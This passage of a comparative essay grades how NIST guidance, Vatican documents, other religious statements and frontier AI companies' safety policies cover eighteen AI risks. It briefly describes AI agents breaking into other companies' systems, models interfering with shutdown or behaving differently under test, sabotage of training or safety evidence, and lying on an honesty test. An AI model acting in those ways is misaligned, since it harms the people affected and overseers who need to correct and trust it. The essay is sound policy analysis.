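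The free-speech argument is weaker because NIST can't punish companies that ignore its advice. Some of the harm from misinformation is also hard to dismiss as a matter of opinion. NIST gives the example of a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon that spread online and briefly pushed down the stock market. On diversity, critics can point out that the framework relies on each organisation to find its own risks, so it matters who takes part. A team in which everyone speaks standard American English may not notice that a voice system misunderstands other accents. NIST could keep most of this benefit by asking for varied experience and expertise without using the disputed terms. The advice on misinformation would be harder to replace, because the White House wants the subject itself removed.

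NIST has been slow to finish the revision. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* page described version 1.0 as "being revised" in June 2026, and in August, more than a year after the instruction, NIST said a new version was still in progress. The trade guide *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026) advises companies not to wait, because the framework's basic structure is stable. That seems sensible. A careful company can keep assessing misinformation or energy use even if the new edition drops them, but a less careful one would lose a reminder to do so.

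### Newer work on agents and security

Galdon Clavell and colleagues point out that the major AI regulations came before companies began using agents widely. NIST's two documents did too. The 2024 profile mentions autonomous agents in passing, in a list of security threats. Most of its twelve risks concern the text or images a model produces.

NIST has since started several projects on agents or security. The most relevant is a draft report on adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on AI systems, which NIST (2026) released on 9 November. The draft classifies attacks on agents by the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, and by the stage at which they happen. It also describes defences. It is open for comment until 18 December 2026, and NIST intends it to inform later standards and practice guides.

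The draft refers to "Super Intelligence (SI)" where NIST used to write "artificial intelligence". NIST seems to have made this change generally, since the topic list on its *Search Publications* page in December 2026 included super intelligence but not AI. The draft is for anyone who develops, uses or oversees "SI systems", which evidently include ordinary AI products and not just machines far cleverer than people.

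NIST's other work is at an earlier stage or has a narrower purpose. In April 2026 it published a concept note for a profile on AI in critical infrastructure. In July it announced an evaluation platform that will use exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas (Kelley 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). *NIST AI 600-1*, a page in an anonymous online reference work, reports that the generative AI profile was unchanged in early 2026 and that a February initiative by CAISI, NIST's centre for AI standards, was the first sign of coming guidance on agents. Another page in the same work, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, lists a draft profile on AI and cybersecurity. It also says that versions of NIST's standard security controls for generative AI and agents were expected in the second half of 2026, though NIST had set no date.

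None of these projects, as NIST or these other sources describe them, is mainly about loss of control. The November draft comes closest, because an attacker who hijacks an agent takes control away from its owner. But the draft is about attacks, and there is no attacker when an agent breaks into another company's computers to help with its assigned task.

NIST's older documents do contain advice on stopping a system. In 2023 NIST called for ways to disengage or deactivate AI that doesn't behave as intended, and for people with clear responsibility for doing so. In 2024 it added plans to halt development, criteria for switching a system off and procedures for reporting incidents to whoever can make that decision. This would help with most failures, but NIST assumes that the off switch will work. It doesn't advise developers to test whether a model would interfere with its own shutdown or behave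 differently when it detects a test. TC260's 2026 framework describes both behaviors.

### Grades and missing risks

The grades below, which can't exceed 2 for voluntary advice, cover the 2023 framework and the 2024 profile and leave out unfinished drafts.

| Risk | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 2 | Tests of how well systems work for different groups |
| Privacy | 2 | Checks for personal data in output |
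| False or harmful content | 2 | Fact-checking, filters and content tracing |
| Politically forbidden content | 0 | No provision |
| Manipulation and emotional dependence | 2 | Advice on emotional entanglement, including when a company withdraws a product |
| Cyberattack | 2 | Security measures and simulated attacks |
| CBRN | 2 | Test plans before development and reviews of training data |
| Loss of control | 1 | Deactivation plans, but nothing on systems that resist them |
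| AI that automates AI research | 0 | No provision |
| Job loss | 1 | Labour markets mentioned as an example |
| Concentration of power | 0 | Reliance on a few models treated only as a technical weakness |
| Environmental cost | 2 | Estimates of energy and water use |
| Exploited labour in the supply chain | 2 | Checks on labour practices and workers' wellbeing |
| Foreign control of the supply chain | 1 | "Geopolitical alignment" listed among supply-chain risks |
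| Military use | 0 | No provision |
| A degraded idea of the human person | 0 | No direct provision, though a warning about reducing human behaviour to numbers comes close |
| Harm to AI systems themselves | 0 | No provision |
| Failures among interacting AI agents | 1 | Interactions between AI systems named as a source of risk |

The 1 for loss of control is a compromise, because NIST never names the danger but its advice on deactivation would reduce it. China's framework gets a 2 because it names the danger and proposes circuit breakers to deal with it.

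Neither the 2023 framework nor the 2024 profile advises anyone to do anything about job loss. The framework mentions AI that replaces human activity only as a measurement problem, since testers need to know how well people did the work before they can judge the software. A footnote to the profile notes that employees and employers are both thinking about the disruption. The reason for the omission may be that, as NIST's appendix on testing says, current methods can't precisely estimate AI's wider economic and social effects. That is a good reason not to publish a forecast, but NIST could still have suggested that employers count the jobs they are about to cut, which they can do without one.

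The NIST framework comes close to discussing the concentration of power when it describes how many products depend on a small number of models. It warns that an error in one of those models could spread to all the products built on it. It doesn't discuss how much influence the model's owner gains over the businesses that depend on it, or what a government could do with the same technology.

Neither the framework nor the profile excludes military use from its scope, but neither discusses choosing targets or making decisions in war. NIST wrote the framework for every sector, so a defence ministry could use it. The profile does recommend consulting national security professionals when a system may raise national security risks, and links this to weapons knowledge, dangerous content and cyberattacks. Other federal documents may cover military AI, so the gap may not be an oversight.

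The profile's exclusion of future systems probably explains why it doesn't mention AI that automates AI research. It doesn't explain why the profile leaves out job loss and the concentration of power, since neither depends on AI becoming much more advanced than it was in 2024.

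## What do religious documents leave out?

*Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical on AI, discusses at length several risks that the EU, China and NIST omit or mention only briefly, including job loss, autonomous weapons, and the treatment of people who label data or mine minerals. It doesn't mention superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), human extinction or biological weapons. Other religious documents leave out different risks. The Vatican discussed superintelligence and human survival in a January 2025 note, and a group of American evangelicals wrote in 2019 that they expected AI to far surpass many human abilities.

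### The ideas behind the pope's list

Leo XIV starts from Catholic social teaching, the Church's teaching on economic and political life, which began with Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum* in 1891. According to Levin's *Pope Leo’s First AI Encyclical*, the Church had until then mostly asked Christians to help poor people directly, for example by giving them bread, and afterwards it also asked them to change the conditions that kept people poor. Leo XIV therefore pays less attention to how AI systems work than to how they change people's lives.

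His most basic idea is human dignity. Catholics believe God gives every person a worth that doesn't depend on ability, wealth or conduct. By that standard, some outcomes are harmful even if nobody is poorer. Suppose a company replaces its translators with AI and pays them generously to leave. *Antiqua et Nova*, the January 2025 note from two Vatican departments, describes work as a means of personal growth and of building relationships. On that view, the translators have lost something the payment doesn't replace.

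Subsidiarity is the principle that people should make decisions at the most local level that can handle them. A family should decide how to raise its children, and a city how to plan its streets. Earlier popes used the principle mainly against overbearing governments. Leo extends it to technology companies, because the highest level today is "not the State, but rather major economic and technological actors" (quoted in First Things' *Magnifica Humanitas, a Missed Opportunity?*). Under this principle, a town's residents should have some say before a distant company changes an algorithm in a way that affects what the whole town reads.

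Leo borrows the term "technocratic paradigm" from his predecessor, Pope Francis. It means the habit of deciding questions that are really about people on the basis of efficiency, control and profit. One example in the 2025 note is using AI to choose which patients get treatment, mainly on economic grounds. The Vatican would object to this even if the software made no errors.

Leo also says that AI "needs to be disarmed", a demand that extends well beyond weapons. The religion forum The Immanent Frame explains it as giving up the mentality of domination in the pursuit of geopolitical or commercial power. Two chatbot companies racing to release the larger model would need to disarm in this sense, even if neither sells anything to an army. In paragraph 200, Leo calls for a shared international framework to curb the technological arms race but gives few details of what it should contain.

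### The risks in the encyclical

The encyclical is nearly 43,000 words long, and much of it concerns Catholic doctrine, social media or war in general. The table shows where Leo deals with the main risks from AI.

| Paragraphs | Risk | Leo's concern |
|---|---|---|
| 95, 108 to 110 | Concentrated power | A few private companies control technology that affects everyone |
| 100 | Simulated relationships | People grow dependent on machines that imitate friendship or love |
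| 101 | Environmental cost | AI uses large amounts of energy and water |
| 102 to 105 | Delegated judgment | Biased systems look neutral, and people use them to avoid responsibility |
| 107 | Values set by a few | Whoever controls a model chooses its morality |
| 115 to 117 | Transhumanism | People treat human limits as defects for technology to remove |
| 148 to 156 | Work | AI puts people out of work |
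| 171 | Social control | Surveillance gives the powerful a hold over everyone else |
| 173 | Hidden labour and mining | Workers label data, moderate content and dig up minerals in bad conditions |
| 178 | Data colonialism | Powerful companies take data from poorer countries and keep most of the benefit |
| 182 onward | War | Armies let machines make lethal decisions |

Paragraph 107 is probably the most distinctive. It concerns alignment, the effort to make AI act on human values, which many safety researchers consider the central problem of their field. Leo objects that successful alignment would leave open whose values the AI acts on. A company could train a model that never lies or helps a criminal, and still spread its own moral views to hundreds of millions of users who had no part in choosing them. Making AI behave more ethically, he writes, is "not enough if that morality is determined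 by a few". He wants open discussion of the ethical rules companies build into their models, and political involvement strong enough to slow development.

On jobs, Leo recommends retraining, help for people who change careers and new forms of taxation. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) argues that retraining works for small-scale unemployment but would be useless if AI companies automate as much work as they hope to. It adds that Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, speaking at the encyclical's launch, was clearer than the pope about the need to redistribute wealth globally. Levin also doubts that the remedies would be enough. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, thinks Leo neglects the prosperity that automation has brought over two centuries and never properly asks whether paid work should remain the centre of society once machines can free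 people from it.

Both criticisms have some merit, but even Leo's weakest proposal goes further than the EU, Chinese and NIST documents, which offer no remedy for job loss.

Transhumanism is the belief that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Leo criticises it without condemning every version, and asks for "accepting the limits and weakness of humanity". Levin calls this wise but finds it hard to apply. Cancer is a weakness written into human genes, yet the Church supports cancer research. But most people would agree that society should accept and value people with intellectual disabilities as they are. Treatments that slow ageing fall between these cases, and Leo doesn't discuss them.

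The passage on simulated relationships has annoyed some conservative Catholics. Leo writes in paragraph 100 that a machine's imitation of friendship or even love "can be engaging and at times genuinely helpful". First Things calls this an "incredibly damaging" statement, because chatbots designed to flatter have drawn people into emotional dependence, psychosis and suicide. The magazine would have preferred the pope to concentrate on machines that seem conscious and can manipulate people better than humans can. It complains that he dwells instead on topics "familiar to the progressive left", such as data centres, biased data and the wages of data labellers in Africa.

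*First Things* is right that the Vatican had been firmer before. In paragraph 62 of the 2025 note, the two departments say that people should always avoid misrepresenting AI as a person, and that doing so to defraud someone is a grave wrong. The magazine's complaint about labellers is less convincing. It accepts that many of these problems are real but considers them secondary to the new evils of AI, even though some labellers look at violent images all day so that a chatbot will refuse to describe them.

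Data colonialism and TC260's worry about foreign chips both concern a country's dependence on foreign technology, but Leo is thinking of countries that have little to bargain with. He returned to the subject in August 2026, when he told a group of Catholic legislators that AI could become a tool of "economic colonialism" and that algorithms were creating a new form of domination, as Gioino (2026) reports in *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*.

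The pope's position on war is among the clearest in the encyclical. He says nobody may leave a lethal or otherwise irreversible decision to AI, because such a decision requires a conscience and someone who takes responsibility for it. He also fears that AI will make force easier to use by distancing people from the results. He was free to address the subject directly because he has no significant army and, unlike the EU, no member states whose jurisdiction he must respect.

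### What the Vatican wrote sixteen months earlier

*Antiqua et Nova*, which Pope Francis approved in January 2025, is far shorter than the encyclical, at 117 paragraphs. It covers most of the same social harms, including surveillance, deepfakes, lost jobs and autonomous weapons, and has several passages with no counterpart in *Magnifica Humanitas*.

In paragraph 9, the Vatican describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a single system that could perform any task within the scope of human intelligence. It notes that some people expect AGI to lead to superintelligence, while others fear that such developments could "one day eclipse the human person". In paragraph 45, it says that as models become better at learning on their own, people may lose some of their ability to keep them serving human purposes. The Vatican calls this a critical question but doesn't propose an answer.

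The Vatican discusses human survival in paragraph 101 of the note, in the section on war. It reports that some AI researchers see an "existential risk" in technology that could threaten whole regions or humanity itself, and says this danger "demands serious attention". It reasons that machines able to kill precisely without a human operator are only a small step from machines able to destroy on a large scale. AI safety researchers usually make a different argument, that a system with no military purpose could cause a catastrophe while pursuing some other goal. The note includes both parts of that argument, weaker control (in paragraph 45) and threats to survival, but doesn't connect them.

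In the next paragraph, the two departments write that the theoretical risks deserve attention, but that the "more immediate and pressing concern" is what malicious people might do with AI. They don't name biological weapons as an example, so the note covers that subject no better than the encyclical does.

The note also covers the religious danger of idolatry, the worship of something people have made. According to paragraphs 104 to 106, some people turn to AI for meaning that only God can give. AI may be more seductive than the idols in the Bible, which had mouths but couldn't speak, because a chatbot at least appears to speak. The Vatican concludes that AI's worshippers would really be worshipping humanity, since people made the machine and supplied everything it learned from. Leo doesn't discuss religious uses of AI in the encyclical, although companies already sell conversations with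 a simulated Jesus.

### The argument over superintelligence and extinction

Critics who work on AI safety noticed these omissions within days. Transformer called the encyclical "woefully dated" and compared its passages on biased algorithms, water use and control of data to an AI ethics paper from 2022. It mainly objected that Leo never discusses AGI or the catastrophic risks that leading scientists associate with it. It contrasted this with the 2025 note, and with a warning from Paolo Benanti, a friar who advises the Vatican on AI, that superintelligence must not be developed without enough oversight.

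Häggström likes much of the encyclical and hopes the Church will become an ally against reckless AI companies. But he calls it "bizarre" that such a wide-ranging text doesn't discuss a misaligned superintelligence, and fears that readers will conclude from this that the risk is too remote to consider. He traces the omission to paragraph 99, where Leo says that AI systems "merely imitate certain functions of human intelligence" and don't understand what they produce. Häggström suggests that someone who believes this may easily assume that AI could never become capable enough to challenge humanity.

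The assumption doesn't follow from paragraph 99, though that may well be how the omission came about. Leo also says there that AI often surpasses people in speed and computing power. A chess program doesn't understand what winning means, yet it beats every grandmaster. Similarly, an AI agent wouldn't need a conscience or an inner life to disable a power grid. The Church could add a warning about superintelligence without changing anything in the paragraph.

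A reader commenting on *RTMH Pope Leo's Magnifica Humanitas on AI* offers a theological explanation for the omission. Christians expect Christ to return, and the reader thinks an AI takeover would be hard to fit into that story. This seems unlikely to be the main reason, since in 2025 the Vatican did mention the destruction of humanity.

One answer from Leo's defenders is that he set out to do something else. Cusack (2026), in *Reactions to Magnifica Humanitas reveal anxieties of the AI age*, argues that the pope is writing social doctrine and not science fiction, and that his subject is who governs the systems on which work, communication and war increasingly depend. The Immanent Frame likewise judges that the encyclical achieves its aim of putting AI risk in terms of Catholic teaching. Leo's statement in paragraph 97 that the encyclical isn't comprehensive supports this defense.

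This is a fair defence against the charge of incompleteness, but it doesn't explain the choice of subjects. Leo discusses nuclear weapons and the faults of GDP as a measure of prosperity, and he quotes Gandalf. Superintelligence would also have fitted his theme of power unusually well, because a few companies are trying to build it, everyone would live with the result, and almost nobody outside those companies has a say. The Tower of Babel, which Leo uses throughout as an image of reckless human ambition, would have suited the subject well.

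Other defenders distrust speculation, especially from the people selling the product. UnHerd's *Pope Leo's encyclical fails to tackle the AI threat* (2026) cites the scholar Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype", meaning dire warnings about a technology that work as advertising for it. An executive who warns that his software may enslave the world is also telling investors how powerful it is. Despite its headline, the article praises Leo for avoiding this kind of talk. A reader who replied to *Transformer* argued that nobody knows whether AI will keep improving at the same rate, and that warnings that look exaggerated could backfire. Popes also write encyclicals to last for generations. Leo says in paragraph 98 that any statement about AI runs the risk of "becoming quickly outdated", which is a good reason to avoid predictions.

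But leaving things out can also make a document outdated. The first break-ins by AI agents under test came to light within months of its publication. A document can also warn of a danger without predicting it, as the Vatican did in 2025 when it reported researchers' fears and said they deserved attention. Some of the worry about superintelligence also comes from people with nothing to sell, including many academics and former employees who want the companies to slow down.

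The last defence is that present harms should come first. Data labellers are underpaid now, and people are already losing work. An institution with a special duty to the poor has good reason to begin with these harms, especially when wealthy companies would rather discuss the distant future. This justifies giving present harms most of the space, but not leaving out catastrophic risk, which could have been covered in a paragraph or two without neglecting the labellers.

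Leaving out biological weapons is harder to defend on any of these grounds. The risk doesn't depend on AGI, only on a model that can explain dangerous biology to someone who couldn't otherwise have managed it. Governments that are cautious about superintelligence, including China's, have included weapons knowledge in their frameworks. The Church has also condemned indiscriminate weapons for decades, so Leo could have restated its position and applied it to AI in one sentence.

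Some measures Leo asks for would also help against dangers he doesn't name. He recommends evaluating AI carefully and sometimes adopting it more slowly. He also asks for an international agreement to curb the arms race, which would give safety researchers more time. Levin reads the call to disarm AI as direct support for international work on AGI safety. But he finds the absence of AGI and catastrophic risk from the encyclical "notable" compared with the 2025 note, and he wants another encyclical on them, preferably before AGI arrives.

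Pope Leo has since spoken about these risks. On 28 September 2026, on a flight home from France, a reporter asked him what the United States and China should do to prevent AI from posing catastrophic risks. President Trump had called fears of rogue AI a hoax. Leo replied that he wasn't in "panic mode" and slept at night, but that the experts' concerns weren't "fake news" and people should take them seriously, as Winfield reports in *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not ‘fake news’*. He also criticised technology executives who want no guardrails, according to The Straits Times' *Pope Leo says concerns about AI doom are not 'fake news'* (2026).

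These remarks suggest that Leo probably considers the danger real. They don't fill the gap in the encyclical, because an answer at a press conference has little teaching authority and he proposed only that leaders meet and talk. Cusack observes that each reviewer found in the encyclical the aspect of AI they already feared most. Reviewers who looked for what was missing probably also found what they already feared most.

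### Whether AI can be harmed

Paragraph 99 is also relevant to the risk that people might mistreat AI systems with interests of their own. Leo says that artificial intelligences "do not undergo experiences" and "do not feel joy or pain". If he is right, nobody can be cruel to them, so this risk doesn't exist.

Levin notices that Leo rejects consciousness in current AI but doesn't rule out that a future model could suffer. Levin approves of this because scientists and theologians have hardly begun to discuss the question. First Things reads the paragraph as settling the question permanently, and wishes Leo had said outright that AI will only ever mimic what is human. Leo's use of the present tense slightly favors Levin's reading. But Leo's reasons, that AI has no body and doesn't mature through relationships, would apply to most systems that anyone is likely to build soon.

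The opinion article *Beyond Anthropos*, in DT Next, also objects that an ethics built only on human dignity would give no protection to an AI system that became conscious, just as one built on a single nation's interests gives none to foreigners. It adds that Leo never mentions the billions of animals whose lives AI already affects, although Pope Francis wrote about other creatures with much more concern. The omission of animals is more pressing, since there is little doubt that pigs can suffer.

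### Statements from other faiths

The Rome Call for AI Ethics is the best-known document with signatories from several religions. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body, launched it in February 2020, when Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and an Italian government minister signed it. Its six principles are transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Representatives of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel and the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, a Muslim organisation, joined in January 2023. The Archbishop of Canterbury signed in April 2024, and Buddhist and Hindu leaders were among those who signed in Hiroshima that July.

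The range of signatories is impressive, but the Call commits them to very little. A short text that Microsoft and Jewish and Muslim signatories can all accept is bound to leave out whatever they disagree about. Its six principles would fit easily into NIST's list of the qualities of trustworthy AI. The Call opposes AI whose only goals are profit or the replacement of workers, and it calls for care of the environment. It doesn't mention autonomous weapons, superintelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Pope Francis called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons in his message to the Hiroshima meeting, but the signatories endorsed the Call, not his message.

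Protestants have no common authority, so no single statement represents them all. The Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles* in April 2019. It leaves out AI's environmental impact and the conditions of data labellers. Its twelve articles cover bias, privacy, work, war and policing, among other subjects. One article condemns the use of AI for sexual pleasure, which secular frameworks rarely address except where children or consent are involved. The article on work warns against using AI as a reason to live a life of pure leisure.

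The evangelicals were more direct than Leo about very capable AI, and much less worried. They expected AI to far surpass many human abilities, but wrote that they did not fear the future, because nothing people create could defeat God's plan or replace humanity as the bearer of God's image. They therefore accepted the premise of the argument about superintelligence but rejected its most alarming conclusion on theological grounds. They also said that people should never hand governing authority to AI, however advanced it becomes. Their statement predates ChatGPT, and some of the signatories may well have changed their minds since.

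Rabbis often deal with new technology by answering questions of religious law. Rabbi Daniel Nevins did this in *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*. The law committee of the Conservative movement, one of the main branches of American Judaism, approved the paper in 2019, though Orthodox Jews don't recognise the committee's rulings. Nevins asks whether people are responsible for what machines do on their behalf, and whether machines may make life-or-death decisions in medicine, transport or war. He also asks whether a robot could perform a religious duty, and whether it could ever count as a person. The paper discusses that last question more than most secular frameworks do. But its questions are mainly about individual conduct, and it covers the labour market and the power of companies less.

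Muslim scholars have often started from the higher objectives of Islamic law, which traditionally include protecting religion, life, the intellect, the family and property. *Islamic virtue-based ethics for artificial intelligence* (Raquib et al., 2022) takes this approach. These objectives make some harms easier to see; for example, protecting the intellect gives a reason to object when students let AI do their thinking, even if no one has deceived them or leaked their data. But the objectives are far older than computers, so someone has to work out what each implies for risks such as agents that resist being shut down.

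Buddhist writers tend to start from suffering and from compassion for every being that can feel it. *The Ethics of AI and Robotics: A Buddhist Viewpoint* (Hongladarom, 2020) argues that a good machine must combine technical and ethical excellence. An ethics concerned with all sentient beings includes animals, and would include an AI system if it could suffer. It is therefore well suited to addressing harm to non-human beings, a risk that *Magnifica Humanitas* excludes almost by definition.

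Works by individual scholars don't have the standing of an encyclical and shouldn't be compared with one as if each represented a whole religion. A topic missing from Hongladarom's book, for example, shouldn't be counted as a gap in Buddhism. But the differences between the texts show that belief in God, or in a special human dignity, doesn't lead to any one list of risks.

### Grades for the eighteen risks

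The grades below cover only the two Vatican documents, and clear moral guidance counts as a provision. Where the documents' grades differ, the Vatican's overall grade is the higher of the two, because Pope Leo hasn't withdrawn the note.

| Risk | 2026 encyclical | 2025 note | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 2 | 2 | People must answer for biased decisions by AI |
| Privacy | 2 | 2 | Limits on surveillance |
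| False or harmful content | 2 | 2 | Duties of producers and users to check what they share |
| Politically forbidden content | 0 | 0 | No provision |
| Manipulation and emotional dependence | 1 | 2 | The note rejects presenting AI as a person |
| Cyberattack | 1 | 0 | Mentioned as part of modern warfare |
| CBRN | 0 | 0 | Nuclear weapons discussed, but not AI's help in making them |
| Loss of control | 0 | 1 | The note asks how people will keep control |
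| AI that automates AI research | 0 | 0 | No provision |
| Job loss | 2 | 1 | Retraining, help with new careers and taxation |
| Concentration of power | 2 | 1 | Public debate over the values in AI, and political control |
| Environmental cost | 1 | 1 | General calls for sustainable technology |
| Exploited labour in the supply chain | 2 | 0 | Condemnation of abusive conditions |
| Foreign control of the supply chain | 1 | 0 | Concern for peoples denied access to technology |
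| Military use | 2 | 2 | No lethal decisions by machines |
| A degraded idea of the human person | 2 | 2 | The main theme of both documents |
| Harm to AI systems themselves | 0 | 0 | Leo denies that AI has experiences |
| Failures among interacting AI agents | 0 | 0 | No provision |

Several of these grades could reasonably be one point higher or lower. The 2 for exploited labour is based on a condemnation rather than a plan, although it is clear enough which companies would have to change. Leo calls for a slower race, but the encyclical still gets a 0 for loss of control because those calls don't address what to do with a system that people can no longer stop.

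Neither Vatican document discusses the possibility that AI could help someone with no training make a weapon of mass destruction, and of the omissions here, this comes closest to an oversight. The Holy See, which represents the Church in international relations, has addressed such weapons elsewhere by joining the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. But governments negotiated those treaties long before a chatbot could provide this kind of help.

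## What do AI companies' frontier safety policies leave out?

The frontier safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind cover a few extreme risks, mainly weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and AI that automates AI research. None has a threshold for discrimination, job loss, environmental damage or use by armed forces. The companies say these policies are only for catastrophes and they handle other risks elsewhere. That explains most of the omissions, but not all. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for models that help people carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its policy in 2025, then covered manipulation a year later in a document about its legal duties.

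### How a capability threshold works

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes how the company identifies ways a model could lead to severe harm and works out the minimum capability a model would need for each. Google calls this threshold a Critical Capability Level. Before releasing a new frontier model, staff test how close it comes to the threshold, giving it tools and extra computing power that people outside the company might add. A slightly lower alert threshold gives them time to prepare. If a model reaches the Critical Capability Level, the company adds safeguards, estimates the remaining risk and decides whether it is acceptable.

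Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one of its thresholds for known types of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it to cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic's safeguards at this level include using software to screen conversations for dangerous requests and rewarding outsiders who find ways around the screening. Anthropic also protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any screening.

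Testing a model for dangerous abilities works for risks that depend on what the model can do, but many harms depend partly or entirely on other things. Even simple hiring software can discriminate. Energy use grows with every new data centre, and these tests don't measure it. Job losses depend partly on what models can do, but also on wages, labour law and employers' decisions, so the same model could eliminate far more jobs in one country than in another.

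OpenAI also has explicit criteria for which dangers it tracks. According to C# Corner's *OpenAI Updates Framework to Tackle AI Risks*, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new and hard to remedy. In OpenAI's own wording, the last criterion is that the harm is immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

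Job loss could be large enough to qualify as severe. If five million people each lost a job paying $50,000 a year, they would lose $250 billion in wages in the first year, although their former employers would save some or all of that money. But the policy would probably still leave job loss out because it would fail the other tests. Machines have replaced workers for centuries, so the danger isn't entirely new. It would also probably build up over months or years, and governments could respond with benefits or retraining.

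Companies could base thresholds for slow harms on a model's real-world effects. For AI that automates research, Anthropic and Google test what a model can do and also look at whether AI progress has sped up. A company could similarly commit to act if its customers' use of a model led to a certain number of dismissals. Collecting the figures and separating the model's effect from that of a recession would be difficult, but so is measuring the causes of faster AI progress.

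### The thresholds in force

The table lists the dangers for which each company has set at least one threshold.

| Company | Edition | Dangers with a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons; new chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research in key fields |
| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself |
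| Google DeepMind | 3.1, April 2026 | CBRN; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |

Misaligned AI acts on goals that its developers didn't intend. Anthropic worries mainly about systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets. It thinks serious near-term sabotage is most likely to happen inside an AI company, where a model might tamper with the training of later models or with the evidence that those models are safe.

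Anthropic sets a much higher threshold for new chemical and biological weapons than for known ones. The higher threshold concerns a well-funded team that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, and weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. Neither threshold covers nuclear or radiological weapons. OpenAI also tracks only chemical and biological weapons, while Google's threshold covers all four kinds.

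The missing cyberattack threshold is more surprising, because other companies treat cyberattacks as one of the main dangers and China regards Anthropic's Mythos model as a security risk. Anthropic has detailed plans to stop attackers from stealing its models, and its separate compliance framework for California's SB 53, published in December 2025, covers cyberattacks. Someone who read only the company's best-known policy could easily conclude, wrongly, that Anthropic had overlooked the danger.

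OpenAI's policy sets two levels, High and Critical, for each danger it tracks. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said this required stronger safeguards. The company was already revising the policy by then, as *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August.

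Other developers have similar lists. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, lists twelve companies with such policies, including Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. None is Chinese. Meta's framework of February 2025 was narrower than OpenAI's. It covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and had no threshold for loss of control. Its test was whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe. That test is demanding because a model could make an attack much easier without being the only way to carry it out.

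xAI's framework of August 2025 covered malicious use and loss of control. Unusually, it included a numerical limit for honesty: xAI would release a model only if it lied in fewer than half of the cases on a test called MASK. A number makes the promise easy to check, but a model could lie in 49% of cases and still pass.

The closest Chinese equivalent is a framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. It sets "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" as early warnings, and covers cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. The laboratory also published tests of leading models on seven dangers, including collusion between AI agents. None of the three American policies above has a threshold for collusion, but the rest of the laboratory's list closely resembles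 theirs. It has little in common with GB/T 45654-2025, the Chinese standard for chatbots. Researchers who study advanced models in Shanghai and California seem to have similar concerns, regardless of what their governments regulate.

### AI that automates AI research

The three companies treat faster AI research as a danger mainly because it could bring on other dangers before anyone is ready for them. Google says faster research could reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks. Anthropic adds that very fast progress in fields such as energy, robotics or weapons could upset the global balance of power. Each company sets a different threshold.

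| Company | When a model crosses a threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation |
| OpenAI | High: it helps every researcher as much as a skilled mid-career engineer would have in 2024. Critical: it fully automates AI research |
| Google DeepMind | It has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, or it could do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost |

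The Google wording comes from Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*.

To meet Anthropic's test of doubling the rate of progress, AI must produce two normal years of progress in one. In the company's example, computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, which has the same effect as a ninefold increase in computing power. Because these gains compound, AI would have to produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year, not an 18-fold one. The new rate must also be double the fastest sustained rate Anthropic has observed without much help from AI, measured over at least three generations of models.

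Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the rate of AI progress, but automated research doubled it again, leaving the overall rate unchanged. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, since the two effects might go on cancelling each other out. That definition is reasonable for detecting runaway acceleration, but it could delay a warning, because progress might jump suddenly once chips became plentiful again. The company would already depend heavily on AI for its research, though it might not yet be able to replace all its researchers, which is the other way to cross the threshold.

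Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February 2026, under an earlier edition of its policy, the company decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not fully automate the work of a junior researcher. But Anthropic (2026) wrote that this was becoming hard to rule out confidently, and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. It had already promised to publish sabotage risk reports for its most capable new models so that it would not rely on that judgment alone.

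Outsiders can't easily check any of these thresholds. Google argues that nobody else is likely to put much more effort into automating AI research than it does, so its own rate of progress is good evidence. This may well be true, but only Google can see all of that evidence, and Google would suffer the consequences of deciding that a model had crossed the threshold.

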